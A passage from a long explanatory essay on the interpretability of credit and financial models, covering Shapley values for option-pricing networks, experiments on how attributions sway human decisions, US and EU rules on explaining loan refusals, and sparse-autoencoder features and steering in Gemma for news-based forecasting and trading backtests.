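Brigo and colleagues drew 10,000 random sets of parameters and computed the implied volatilities each set produced at every combination of 11 strikes and 8 maturities. They trained two networks to recover the parameters from these 88 volatilities, keeping 1,500 sets aside for testing. One network was fully connected, with every unit linked to every unit in the next layer. The other was convolutional and scanned the grid of volatilities with small filters, as many image models do.

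Nobody knows the exact attributions that a correct method should give for these networks. What traders do know is roughly which options carry information about each parameter, and the researchers compared the Shapley values with that:

| Parameter | Where the information should be | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting variance | strikes near the current price, short maturities | as expected | near the current price, but long maturities too |
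| Correlation between price and variance | strikes far from the current price, mostly short maturities | as expected | as expected |
| Volatility of the variance | strikes far from the current price, mostly short maturities | as expected | mainly near the current price |
| Long-run variance | long maturities | as expected | as expected |
| Speed of return to the long-run variance | how the smile flattens at long maturities | far strikes, short and long maturities | far strikes, short and long maturities |

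Brigo and colleagues conclude that Shapley values largely match financial intuition about the Heston model, and that LIME, DeepLIFT and LRP do not. The volatilities LIME identified as most influential seemed to lie at random on the grid and could change from run to run. DeepLIFT highlighted short maturities and extreme strikes for the fully connected network, and extreme strikes and maturities around 1.2 years for the convolutional one. LRP highlighted short maturities and extreme strikes for both networks.

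Brigo and colleagues did not compare the methods on quite the same basis. They examined Shapley values for each parameter separately but judged the other methods mostly on heat maps that covered all five parameters at once. When they combined the Shapley values in the same way, the ten most important inputs of the fully connected network were short-maturity options, not necessarily with strikes near the current price. This result is close to what LRP showed. The ranking of the methods is provisional until someone analyzes the other methods parameter by parameter, which the researchers list as future work.

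It is also unclear what a mismatch means. The convolutional network's Shapley values for the starting variance looked wrong, which could be because the network used the wrong options or because the Shapley values misdescribed it. The network's errors suggest the first explanation, since on test data it missed the starting variance by 6.47% on average, against 1.07% for the fully connected network. But the researchers had removed the correlations from only the fully connected network's inputs before training. If their SHAP estimates relied on independent inputs, the estimates may simply have been more accurate for that network. Neighbouring volatilities also carry overlapping information, so a network could in principle recover the starting variance accurately from options that no trader would look at, and a faithful attribution would then look wrong.

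Brigo and colleagues hope to use Shapley values on models that people understand less well. Readers would have no theory to check those attributions against, so they would have to trust the method based on cases like this one.

### What attributions do to the people who read them

In the Heston test, the researchers read the attributions themselves. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, studied how attributions change what other people believe about the world as well as about the model.

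In the first experiment, 607 laypeople played an investment game. Each player had 10 units of money and saw ten facts about a borrower, including measures of patience, competitiveness and agreeableness. The player could keep the money or invest it, which returned 20 units if the borrower repaid and nothing otherwise. The borrowers were real people who had chosen whether to repay in an earlier study.

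Each player made 10 decisions alone and 20 with a model's help, then decided on the first 10 borrowers again without help. In the middle stage, one group saw only the model's prediction of whether the borrower would repay, and the other saw the same prediction with a LIME attribution drawn as coloured bars. Players did not learn the results of their decisions during the experiment. The table shows how often players made the choice that earned them more.

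| Group | Before | With the model | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Prediction and attribution | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

The attributions made players' decisions worse, and most of the harm involved one trait, competitiveness. The bars showed that it counted against repayment, which players already suspected. Before they used the model, they invested with 56% of the most competitive borrowers and 70% of the others. When the model predicted that a very competitive borrower would repay, players who could see the bars overruled it 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for players who could not. The prediction already reflected competitiveness, so the players who saw the bars seem to have counted it twice.

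In the last stage, when players could no longer see the bars, they still gave competitiveness more than twice the weight they had given it at the start. The bars had also shown that agreeableness, the trait players relied on most, hardly mattered to the model. Players relied on it less while they could see this, but went back to their old view as soon as the bars were gone.

The second experiment tested 153 professionals from the German property industry, who estimated asking prices per square metre for flats. The flats differed only in their city (Frankfurt or Cologne), whether they had a balcony, and the share of Green voters in the district. The experts first stated how much they thought each feature added to the price. They then priced eight flats with no help, with a model's predictions, or with predictions and SHAP attributions in euros. Afterwards, they again stated how much they thought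 each feature added.

Experts did not measurably learn from predictions alone. Those who saw only predictions changed their beliefs by €165 on average, compared with €166 for those without any help. Those who also saw attributions changed their beliefs by €299, in the direction of the attributions. But they learned selectively. Where they were confident to begin with, an attribution that pointed in the same direction as their belief influenced them about three times as much as one that pointed the other way. Where they were unsure, there was no significant difference.

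The experts applied some of what they learned too broadly. The last flat was in Chemnitz, an eastern German city with a very different housing market, and all the experts priced it without help. In Frankfurt and Cologne, the attributions had put the effect of a high Green vote at about +€652 and that of a low one at about −€613. Experts who had seen those attributions valued the Chemnitz flat at an average of €3,140 per square metre if the district had few Green voters and €6,092 if it had many, a gap more than twice as large as the one in the attributions. Experts who had worked without help throughout gave €4,752 and €5,231. The groups were small and the result for districts with many Green voters was only marginally significant, so the exact amounts mean little, but the direction is what one would expect if the experts had treated a local pattern as a general one.

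In these experiments, decisions and understanding did not improve together. Players who saw only predictions made slightly better decisions, although the weights they gave to borrowers' traits did not change significantly. The property experts who saw attributions moved closer to the model's view of the market, but Bauer and colleagues found no significant difference in the accuracy of their prices. Neither experiment measured how well people could read the model itself, which would have required a forward-simulation test on new flats or borrowers.

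More recent experiments come closer to lending but leave the same gap. In the loan-application scenario of *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), high displayed confidence led people to rely more on the AI and reduced the mental effort the task took them. Their accuracy did not differ significantly between forms of assistance. Relying on a confident model is sensible if its confidence is justified, but people making less effort are also less likely to notice when it is wrong.

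In *Trust in Transparency* (2025), participants acted as loan applicants. Each sent ten invented applications to a simulated lender, whose decisions came with no explanation, a ranking of the inputs, more detailed context, or a chance to ask questions. The experimenters encouraged participants to consider whether the explanations were reasonable. The study can show which explanations people find plausible, but participants made no lending decisions that could be judged right or wrong.

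None of these experiments observed loan officers or analysts working on real cases. An officer who sees thousands of files and eventually learns which borrowers default might discover that one of the bars is misleading. She might also have stronger opinions than a layperson, and in the property experiment confident beliefs distorted learning the most.

### What a refused applicant is owed

At least in the United States, the law requires less than an understanding of the model. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, a lender who refuses an applicant must be ready to give her the specific principal reasons. It isn't enough to tell her that she missed the required score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards, according to the rule's text, as quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*

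*Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), says that the lender must give all the principal reasons, and that they must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. But the lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". It can cite "length of residence" without saying whether the applicant's was too short. If the age of her car was a principal reason, the lender must name it even if she can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The commentary also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help her.

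In the example with two lenders, both could send the same notice, "missed payment; high card use". Each notice would be accurate, but only one applicant could get her loan by paying down her cards.

The commentary does not require any one method of choosing the reasons, but it describes two that suit a points-based scorecard. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants, and report the factors on which she fell furthest short. The two methods can rank the factors differently. For example, she might have 10 points for income and 20 for payment history. If applicants who just passed averaged 25 and 30, she fell short by 15 on income and 10 on payment history, so income comes first. If all applicants averaged 28 and 45, the shortfalls are 18 and 25, so payment history comes first.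 Shapley values require the same choice of baseline. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results, but a neural network does not assign points to individual factors, so it is hard to know which results they should resemble.

The CFPB used to address such models directly. According to a summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault, the bureau told lenders in Circular 2022-03 that they could not excuse themselves by saying their technology was too complicated or opaque to understand. In *Circular 2023-03* (2023), it warned that ticking a reason on the standard form is enough only if that reason is specific and was a principal one. The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. In its notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), it argues that much of this guidance had burdened firms without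 going through proper rulemaking, but it does not rule out restoring some of it.

Guidance of this kind was never binding, so its withdrawal left the duty to give specific reasons in place. In an article updated later that month, the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) counted 67 withdrawn documents in all and explained how lawyers could still use the withdrawn interpretations in court. The bureau then amended Regulation B itself in April 2026. *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, lists three changes, none of which concerns refusal notices. One of the three, due to take effect on 21 July 2026, is relevant to opaque models because it removes from the regulation the idea that a lender can discriminate through the effects of a neutral-looking rule, which is how a proxy such as postcode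 usually causes harm.

European law entitles the applicant to more information. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria, using an automated assessment, had judged her creditworthiness insufficient. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The firm told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally, and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest.

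An Austrian court found this inadequate, but the authorities in Vienna declined to make the firm provide more information. The court that heard her next challenge appointed an expert to determine what the firm had to tell her. His list, set out in the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), included the personal data that went into the score, the mathematical formula, the value the firm had assigned to her on each factor, and the intervals within which different people received the same value. So that she could check this information, the firm was also to supply scores calculated under the same rule for the six months before and after hers.

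The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on 27 February 2025 that the explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision, according to the court's own summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can tell which of their data it used and how. A complex formula is not enough, since few people could follow it. If the firm believes that the information contains a trade secret, it must submit it to an authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests, as MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports. A scoring firm is not exempt just because someone else made the final decision. In an earlier case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the court held that a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient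 "draws strongly" on it. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, connects that holding to the Austrian dispute.

The CJEU also suggested that a lender might adequately explain a decision by telling the applicant how much a change in her data would have changed the result. The attributions of 13 and 17 points leave this out. Such an explanation would tell an applicant to the first lender that lower card use would have reduced her risk to 20%, and an applicant to the second that it would have reduced hers only to 27%. The court said only that this could be sufficient, so a firm may still find another way to comply.

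### Models that need no separate explanation

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that lenders should not put themselves in this position. Her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* points out that an explanation added to a complex model cannot match it everywhere, because if it did, nobody would need the original model. The explanation must therefore be wrong for some inputs, and the reader usually can't tell which ones. If it describes the model correctly for 90% of applicants, a loan officer has reason to doubt it for every applicant.

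The two lenders' models show what the alternative looks like. The first can be written as

risk = 10 + 6 (if card use is high) + 10 (if a payment was missed) + 14 (if both),

and the second as 10 + 13 + 17. Anyone can see the interaction, and the explanation is exact because it is the model. Real models of this kind include scorecards, short decision trees and generalised additive models, which give each input its own curve and add up the results. Some of them also include terms for selected pairs of inputs, like the 14 points here.

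Rudin disputes the usual objection that readable models predict less accurately. Her argument covers structured data, that is, tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as income or number of missed payments. For most problems with such data, she argues, many different models are about equally accurate, so at least one of them is likely to be simple. She also argues that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if a readable model performs as well, and that anyone who does use a black box should at least report how accurate the readable alternatives were.

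One of Rudin's early examples comes from credit data. In 2018 FICO, the company behind the most widely used American credit score, held a competition in which teams had to build a black box from data on home-equity loans and then explain it. Rudin's team found that deep networks and linear models differed in accuracy by less than 1% on this data, which was within sampling error, and submitted a readable model instead of a black box.

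One dataset isn't enough to decide this, and broader comparisons are less favourable to the simplest models. Lessmann and colleagues (2015) compared 41 methods on eight credit datasets and found that combining many models beat logistic regression, the industry's traditional choice. But logistic regression is a weak representative of readable models because it normally gives each input a straight-line effect. Kruschel and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning methods on twenty tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability, though their benchmark was general rather than specific to lending.

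The models that compete with readable ones are also improving. Hollmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that TabPFN, a network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables, outperformed earlier methods on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. Most lenders have far more rows than that, and the benchmark was again a general one. Still, a lender who switched to a readable model because it was equally accurate in 2018 would have to repeat the comparison. Even a small difference matters to a large lender, since half a percentage point of accuracy on a million applications a year is 5,000 decisions.

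On ordinary application data, Rudin's demand seems reasonable. The lender should fit a good additive model first, and replace it only if another model performs measurably better on her own borrowers. It would then be much easier to state the reasons for a refusal correctly, and the lender could produce the Viennese expert's list by printing out the model.

An additive model would not guarantee that anyone understood the result. In experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who could see every coefficient of an apartment-pricing model were worse at correcting its obvious mistakes in the main task than people who could not. When inputs such as card balance and card use are correlated, an additive model can also divide an effect between them in many ways that predict equally well, and its curves show only one of them. A loan officer with ten minutes for each file may be unable to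 follow a model with forty curves and a hundred pairwise interactions, even if it is readable in principle.

The argument also depends on inputs that people already understand. A curve for missed payments is informative because people know what a missed payment is. A lender could also fit an additive model to the few thousand numbers a language model uses to represent a company filing, and draw a curve for each, but nobody would know what each number meant.

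## Features inside a language model that reads financial news

In 2024, Golgoon and colleagues tried to understand GPT-2 Small without first translating its internal numbers into something readable. They studied its 144 attention heads, which copy information from one piece of text to another. They gave the model a case in which a man with a credit score of 600 qualified for an $80,000 loan, while a woman with the same income and a score of 800 qualified for only $40,000, and asked whether this was a gender-based violation of fair-lending law. In a second version, both applicants were men. The researchers swapped activations between the two runs, one head at a time, and noted which swaps changed the answer most.

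Five heads stood out, including head 7 in layer 10. But GPT-2 Small could barely do the task. On the version with the woman, it made "Yes" at most 18% more likely than "No". On a simpler set of fair-lending prompts, head 7 in layer 10 had been one of the three heads that pushed the model hardest towards the wrong answer. Even if the result had been clear, a compliance officer would have learned only which head mattered, not what it responds to. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find components that people can name.

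### From a few thousand numbers to a long list of features

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the internal states of a trained language model, without changing the model itself. They run a large amount of text through the model and record its state at one layer for each piece of text. The autoencoder learns to convert each state into a much longer list of numbers and then to rebuild the state from that list.

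The first half, the encoder, takes a state z and computes

h = ReLU(W_enc z + b_enc),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of h is the activation of one feature. The second half, the decoder, computes

ẑ = W_dec h + b_dec.

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so the rebuilt state ẑ is a sum of directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation, plus a constant. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce the loss

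L = ‖z − ẑ‖² + α‖h‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, the sum of the activations multiplied by a constant α that the researchers choose.

The earlier example of credit stress, merger and rate cut, whose directions lie 120° apart, shows the effect of the penalty. Credit stress points along (1, 0). Suppose the state is (2, 0) and the decoder's constant is zero. A list with credit stress at 2 and the other two at 0 rebuilds the state exactly. So does a list with credit stress at 3 and the others at 1, because equal amounts of all three directions cancel out. If α is 0.4, the penalty is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for the first list and 0.4 × 5 = 2.0 for the second. Training therefore favours the list with one active feature, which a person would also find easier to read.

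The penalty also causes the autoencoder to understate how active its features are. If it assigns credit stress an activation of 1.8, the reconstruction error is 0.2² = 0.04 and the penalty is 0.72, for a total of 0.76, which is lower than the 0.8 for the correct activation. Shu and colleagues describe several designs that avoid this. TopK autoencoders keep a fixed number of the largest activations and set the rest to zero. JumpReLU autoencoders set every activation below a learned threshold to zero, and their penalty counts the active features instead of adding up their activations.

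Chen and colleagues used an autoencoder that Google DeepMind had trained on Gemma-2-9B-IT, a fairly small language model with public weights. The autoencoder turns a state of 3,584 numbers into 131,072 features.

### Naming a feature and testing the name

Training gives each feature an index number but no name. Researchers usually label a feature by collecting the passages on which it is most active and asking another language model what they have in common. They can also label it from the output side, by listing the words that the feature's direction makes more likely. According to Shu and colleagues, recent work finds that output-side labels are the better guide to the text a model generates.

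Tatsat and Shater (2025), of Barclays, took a third approach in *Beyond the Black Box*. They prompted Gemma-2B for the meaning of the word "X", increased one feature while the model processed the X, and recorded the definition it gave. For feature 471, the definition was about credit and financial risk. They describe their study as, to their knowledge, the first in finance to understand and use the inner workings of language models, although Golgoon and colleagues had made a similar claim the year before.

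Increasing a feature in this way is called *steering*. If r is the model's state and d is the feature's direction, the researcher replaces r with

r′ = r + αd,

where α now stands for the size of the push, and lets the remaining layers continue from there. Steering can test a label. If a feature really represents credit risk, raising it should change the output in ways that have to do with credit risk. Finding passages that activate the feature can't show this.

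Tatsat and Shater steered feature 471 while the model rated what sentences implied about a company's financial health. People had already rated the same sentences on a five-point scale. Steering raised the number of correct "very positive" ratings from 654 to 953 and cut the number of neutral sentences misrated as "somewhat positive" from 132 to 36. Accuracy improved in every category, so steering did more than push ratings towards the top of the scale. However, Tatsat and Shater compared steering only with no steering. To find out whether credit risk contributed to the improvement, they would also have to steer an unrelated feature equally hard.

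Their other demonstrations show how badly a set of features can fit its intended use. They built a detector for biased language in loan files that measured the share of active features they had linked to bias. The detector flagged a sentence that refused a loan because of default rates among "female entrepreneurs", for which the share was 36%. But the share was 28% for text about an applicant with a stable job and a good credit score. Many of the "bias" features seem to have responded to loan applications in general. The researchers' list of the top fifteen features for finance also included one labelled as being about medical conditions and cholesterol-lowering drugs. They therefore also checked the labels before using finance features to decide when a model should look up official documents.

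### Starting from forty-six topics

General-purpose labels cover everything from recipes to sport, so Chen and colleagues instead started with a list of 46 economic topics, such as Leverage, Financial Distress and Monetary Policy, which they grouped into five themes. A GPT model, told to act as a financial journalist, wrote short phrases about each topic. The researchers ran the phrases through Gemma and recorded each feature's average activation on each topic.

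A formula then assigned the features to topics. Suppose there were only four topics, and a feature's average activations were 8 on Financial Distress, 5 on Leverage, 2 on Inflation and 1 on Commodities. The average of these is 4, which the feature exceeds by 4 on Financial Distress and by 1 on Leverage, so the two topics get shares of 0.8 and 0.2. Each topic's score is its activation times its share, which is 6.4 for Financial Distress and 1.0 for Leverage, so the feature is assigned to Financial Distress.

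The researchers dropped features whose shares were spread over too many topics, then kept the highest-scoring features in each topic until they accounted for 80% of the topic's total score. That left 7,278 features, or 5.6% of the original list. The limit on spread was loose enough that, by the published formula, a feature with equal shares across nine topics would have passed and been named after just one of them. Such a feature would not meet the definition of an interpretable feature in *Position* (2025), which requires a feature's values to correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept.

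To check the labels, Chen and colleagues steered Gemma towards one topic at a time, always with the prompt "Give me 3 finance/economic concepts without explanation". Features assigned to Derivatives produced words such as "option" and "straddle", and those assigned to Governance produced "board" and "succession". The words fitted the label for nearly every topic. This is good evidence for the labels of the features they steered, but they steered only the top three for each topic, a total of 138, or about 2% of the labelled features.

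### Forecasting the economy from the news

The main demonstration used *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2000 to 2021. For each article, Gemma predicted whether the news would increase or decrease each of fourteen economic quantities, or answered that this was uncertain. The researchers averaged its answers over time and compared thirteen of the resulting series with a survey of professional forecasters. They compared the other series, for the S&P 500 share index, with a survey of individual investors.

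For most quantities, Gemma's forecasts were loosely correlated with the professionals'. The correlation was 0.59 for business investment and 0.47 for economic growth, but −0.16 for industrial production. Chen and colleagues consider thirteen of the fourteen results broadly in line with an earlier study that used the same design. They only wanted forecasts sensible enough to be worth analyzing, and they do not claim that Gemma can forecast, since it may have seen much of this history in training.

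To see which features mattered, they multiplied each feature's activation by how sensitive the answer was to that feature. Suppose a feature labelled CAPEX (firms' spending on equipment and buildings) has an activation of 3, and raising it by 1 would add 0.2 to the log-odds of "increase" over "decrease". Its contribution is then about 0.6. Adding up these contributions over each article, then averaging over many articles, gives a profile of each forecast.

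The profiles look sensible. Features about corporate finance made up 61% of the contributions to forecasts of business investment, and most of the weight within that theme was on Investments and CAPEX. Macroeconomics was the leading theme for forecasts of real consumption, at 34%. The activations also changed with the question. A 2019 article reported that the bank BNY Mellon had lost a fund-servicing client and was cutting jobs. The most prominent topic was Passive Investing when the question was about the S&P 500, and Human Resources when it was about employment.

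These percentages are shares of the total across the 46 topics, so they leave out the other 123,794 features and anything the autoencoder failed to capture. Corporate finance might account for 61% of the labelled contributions but a much smaller part of what produced the answer. A sensible profile also does not mean that the forecast is good. For the interest rate on top-rated corporate bonds, the largest theme was financial markets and its largest topic was Fixed Income, but the forecast had a correlation of only 0.09 with the professionals' forecast.

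The study also includes a map of the model's "brain", in which features from the same theme sit close together. The mapping software placed the features using their topic labels as well as their directions, so this grouping is partly built in. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this in their appendix and warn that the map does not independently test the labels.

### The Treasury bill error of 2008

The model did badly at forecasting the interest rate on three-month Treasury bills (short-term US government debt). Its forecasts had a correlation of −0.40 with those of the professionals. Most of the disagreement came from the financial crisis of 2008, when the model predicted that the rate would rise and the professionals expected it to fall.

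The researchers gave Gemma a one-sentence description of a housing crisis and asked for a short explanation. Gemma answered that frightened investors would buy Treasury bills and push up their rates. This is backwards, because higher demand raises a bill's price and so lowers its rate. The answer also left out the central bank, which cuts rates in a crisis.

Chen and colleagues then raised the feature most strongly associated with Quantitative Easing, the policy in which a central bank buys bonds to stimulate the economy. They raised it by the same amount for every article and month. The false rise in 2008 disappeared, and the forecasts followed the professionals' revisions closely. The explanation also changed to one in which the central bank would cut rates.

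This shows that the feature can change the forecast in the right direction, but not that a weak Quantitative Easing feature caused the error, since a strong enough push can override an answer regardless of what produced it. The researchers also knew the correct answer when they chose the feature. A stricter test would fix the feature and the size of the push, then try them on a crisis that wasn't used to choose them.

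The feature's label may be too narrow. After steering, the model's explanation was about cutting short-term rates, which is a different policy from buying bonds, so the feature may represent central banks' responses to a slump more generally. An analyst who took the label literally would expect the feature to be active on news of bond purchases and might be surprised to find it active on an ordinary rate cut. The model's explanation can't settle what the feature represents, because the model's stated reasons only partly match its features.

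### Steering compared with prompting

Economists increasingly use language models as stand-ins for people, for example by telling a model that it is a cautious investor. Chen and colleagues tested whether such an instruction changes only the model's caution. They had Gemma choose between US Treasuries and a fund tracking the S&P 500. In one condition, they used the prompt to make it more risk-averse by 10%, 20%, 30% and so on. In the other, they kept the prompt the same and gradually raised a single risk-aversion feature.

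Steering and prompting both made the safe choice more likely. Steering changed the probability smoothly, but prompting made it jump, even when the researchers asked for changes of one or two percent. Prompting GPT-5.5, a much larger model, produced the same jumps. Part of the contrast comes from how the researchers set the scale. They defined a steering strength of 20% as the push that should move the probability a fifth of the way to certainty, and calculated that push from the model's sensitivity. They had no way to calibrate the words "20% more risk-averse" like this.

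The prompt also changed features unrelated to risk aversion. The largest of these changes was about half the size of the change in risk aversion. To see whether this mattered, the researchers asked questions where caution is irrelevant. In one, Gemma had to choose between two equally risky projects, Alpha, worth $12 million, and Beta, worth $7 million. It chose Alpha at every steering strength, but strong enough instructions to be risk-averse made it switch to Beta. Prompting also led it to answer incorrectly when asked whether bond prices fall as interest rates rise.

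This result is useful for anyone who simulates investors with prompts, but the feature labels could mislead readers. When the model switched to Project Beta, the worse project, features labelled Beta became more active. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that the model confused risk aversion with beta, the finance term for a stock's sensitivity to the market. The features may instead have responded to the project's name. Renaming the projects would show which explanation is right.

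The study measured side effects with the same autoencoder that supplied the steering direction. Steering along one of the autoencoder's own directions is bound to show fewer side effects on this measure than rewriting the prompt, and the measure would miss side effects that arise in later layers.

### What the features earned in a backtest

Two more experiments used Reuters news alerts, most of which consist of a headline and a short summary. The sample contains 2,108,120 alerts about US-listed firms from 2015 to 2024, all published between 4 p.m. and 9 a.m., when the stock market is closed. The simulated portfolios traded during the next day's session.

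The first experiment tried to correct the model's optimism. Gemma rated 67.6% of the alerts positive for the firm's share price, although only 48.7% of the matching returns were above zero. Chen and colleagues turned down a feature for positive sentiment, and at the strongest setting the proportion of positive ratings fell to 58.4%. A portfolio that bought the stocks with positive ratings and bet against the others had a Sharpe ratio of 4.24 without steering and up to 4.51 with the feature turned down. When the researchers instead prompted the model to be less optimistic, it rated almost every alert negative, and the portfolio lost most of its predictive value. The gain from steering is modest, and the researchers tried several strengths on the same ten years of data, so a trader in 2015 wouldn't have known which one to pick.

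In the second experiment, the features themselves served as inputs to a simple statistical model that predicted whether a stock would go up. Each year the researchers fitted it on the previous four years and then traded on its predictions, buying the top fifth of firms and betting against the bottom fifth. They compared the labelled features with the model's raw final-layer numbers:

| Inputs | Sharpe ratio, equal amounts in each firm | Sharpe ratio, amounts in proportion to firm size | Correct predictions |
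|---|---|---|---|
| Raw numbers | 3.67 | 1.55 | 50.90% |
| 10 labelled features | 3.44 | 1.73 | 50.92% |
| 50 labelled features | 3.84 | 1.71 | 51.14% |
| All 7,278 labelled features | 5.22 | 1.99 | 51.45% |

The result for 50 features looks the most promising for a human reader, who could learn 50 names but not 7,278. However, the choice of features for early years depended on data from later ones, because the researchers ranked features by their average importance over all the training periods and used the same 50 every year. The result for the full list does not have this problem.

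It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the labels, because there are about twice as many labelled features as raw numbers, and the features appear to come from an earlier layer of the model. Comparing the labelled features with 7,278 features picked at random, or with the raw numbers from the same layer, could isolate the effect of choosing economic features.

None of the Sharpe ratios include trading costs, which the portfolios would incur every day because they open at the start of each session and close at the end. If buying and later selling a stock costs 0.1% of the amount traded, the costs over 252 trading days add up to about 25% of the money in the stocks the portfolio buys, and about as much again for those it bets against. The highest ratios come from putting equal amounts into every firm, including small ones, whose shares usually cost more to trade. Weighting by firm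 size gives ratios less than half as high, which are probably closer to what a fund could achieve before costs.

Google released Gemma 2 in 2024, so its training text probably covered most of the sample period and could have included information about the returns it was used to predict. Chen and colleagues took one direct precaution. They labelled the features using only invented phrases, with no real news or returns. Otherwise they rely on comparing the two portfolios, since memorised information cannot explain the difference between them if both benefit from it equally. They also cite evidence that smaller models are less likely to memorise daily returns. The comparison supports the claim that 5.22 is better than 3.67 only if the features and the raw numbers contain equal amounts of memorised information, and two layers of a model could differ in that. Even if the amounts are equal, memorisation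 could inflate both figures. A cleaner test would use only news published after the model's training ended.

### Whether anyone has read the features

Chen and colleagues compare their method to a brain scan, but people played a limited part in reading the results. People chose the 46 topics, a language model wrote the phrases that stood for each topic, and a formula matched features to topics. No analyst had to predict where a feature would be active in a new article or what the model would forecast. Of the five abilities that would show that a person can read a model, the study comes closest to naming features, but a procedure named them rather than a person.

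Fixing the topics in advance also limits what anyone could find. If Gemma represents a pattern in the news that economists have no word for, the feature for it may respond weakly to all 46 topics and drop out of the list, or it may respond to one of them by association and be given that topic's name. Either way, the procedure hides the concepts that only the model has, which are the ones a trader might pay to learn about.

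The missing experiment would not be hard to run. An analyst would see a feature's label and a few examples, then mark which alerts in a new batch she expects to activate the feature. As a baseline, a second analyst would do the same with only the name of the topic, since someone who has never seen the feature could still guess plenty of likely passages from the name "Financial Distress".

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents a tool in which a user types a sentence and sees whether a given feature is active on it. Two of the researchers are from the lender Capital One and one is from Northeastern University. Their example is a feature for sports statistics in a model that sorts news by topic. The tool also shows how the feature relates to the model's predictions and errors. A bank could turn the tool into a forward-simulation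 test by having users guess whether the feature is active before they see the result.

### Whether the features belong to the model

Even perfect scores on such a test would leave open whether another autoencoder would find the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. With about 131,000 features on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, the autoencoders shared only 30% of their features. They conclude that a list of features is a useful way to divide up a model's activations but should not be treated as the complete list of features the model uses. An analyst who learned one autoencoder's features might therefore have to start again with another's.

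Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) replied in detail in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature of one had a close match in the others. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other autoencoders, but most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. Removing the stable features damaged the autoencoders' reconstructions of the layer's states and GPT-2's next-word predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features tended to respond to superficial parts of the text, such as word fragments or punctuation.

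The unstable features also captured some structure. Together, those from one autoencoder covered much the same part of the activation space as those from another, but divided it differently, as two people might draw different axes on the same sheet of paper. Gerasimov and colleagues also collected features from several autoencoders and built a new one from those that reappeared most often, without making the reconstruction worse. A bank could do the same and ask its staff to learn only the stable features. Chen and colleagues used a single autoencoder, so their results do not show how many of the 7,278 features are stable.

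Features can also split, so that several share what a person would regard as one concept. The brain scan has an average of 158 features per topic. Those under Leverage may capture useful distinctions, such as between a firm taking on debt and one struggling to repay it, or they may be fragments of one idea, and the shared label doesn't show which. Plausible labels are also easy to produce. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work in which automatic methods generated plausible descriptions of features from language models with random weights, which had never learned anything. The steering results are stronger evidence than the labels, because a feature that reliably makes a model talk about options must have some connection to options.

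Another objection is that the autoencoder doesn't capture everything in the model's states. Shu and colleagues cite a study in which replacing a model's states with the autoencoder's reconstructions made it perform about as badly as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem when they steer the model, because they add a direction to the original state and leave the rest unchanged. Their breakdowns of forecasts still have the problem, because whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct can affect a forecast without appearing under any topic.

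Sparse autoencoders have also done poorly against simpler methods. In *AxBench* (2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues tested several ways to detect and steer concepts in Gemma 2 models, including the 9B size. Prompting steered best, and the difference between average activations with and without a concept detected it better than sparse autoencoders did. These results may be compatible with the risk-aversion experiment, because *AxBench* measured whether the output expressed the concept and still made sense, while Chen and colleagues measured whether other concepts stayed the same. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that classifiers built on sparse-autoencoder features did not consistently beat ordinary ones, even in settings chosen to favour the features.

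Concept directions are the natural alternative to the features in the brain scan. Chen and colleagues already had phrases about each of their 46 topics, so they could have used them to find one direction per topic without an autoencoder. They could then have checked whether the 46 directions explained the forecasts and predicted returns as well as the 7,278 features did. If the directions had done as well, analysts would have had far less to learn.

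One explanation for the poor results is that researchers have used sparse autoencoders for the wrong job. *Position* recommends using the tool to discover unknown concepts. Someone who already has a list of topics can look for each one directly, but finding a concept that nobody thought to list requires a method that doesn't need a list.

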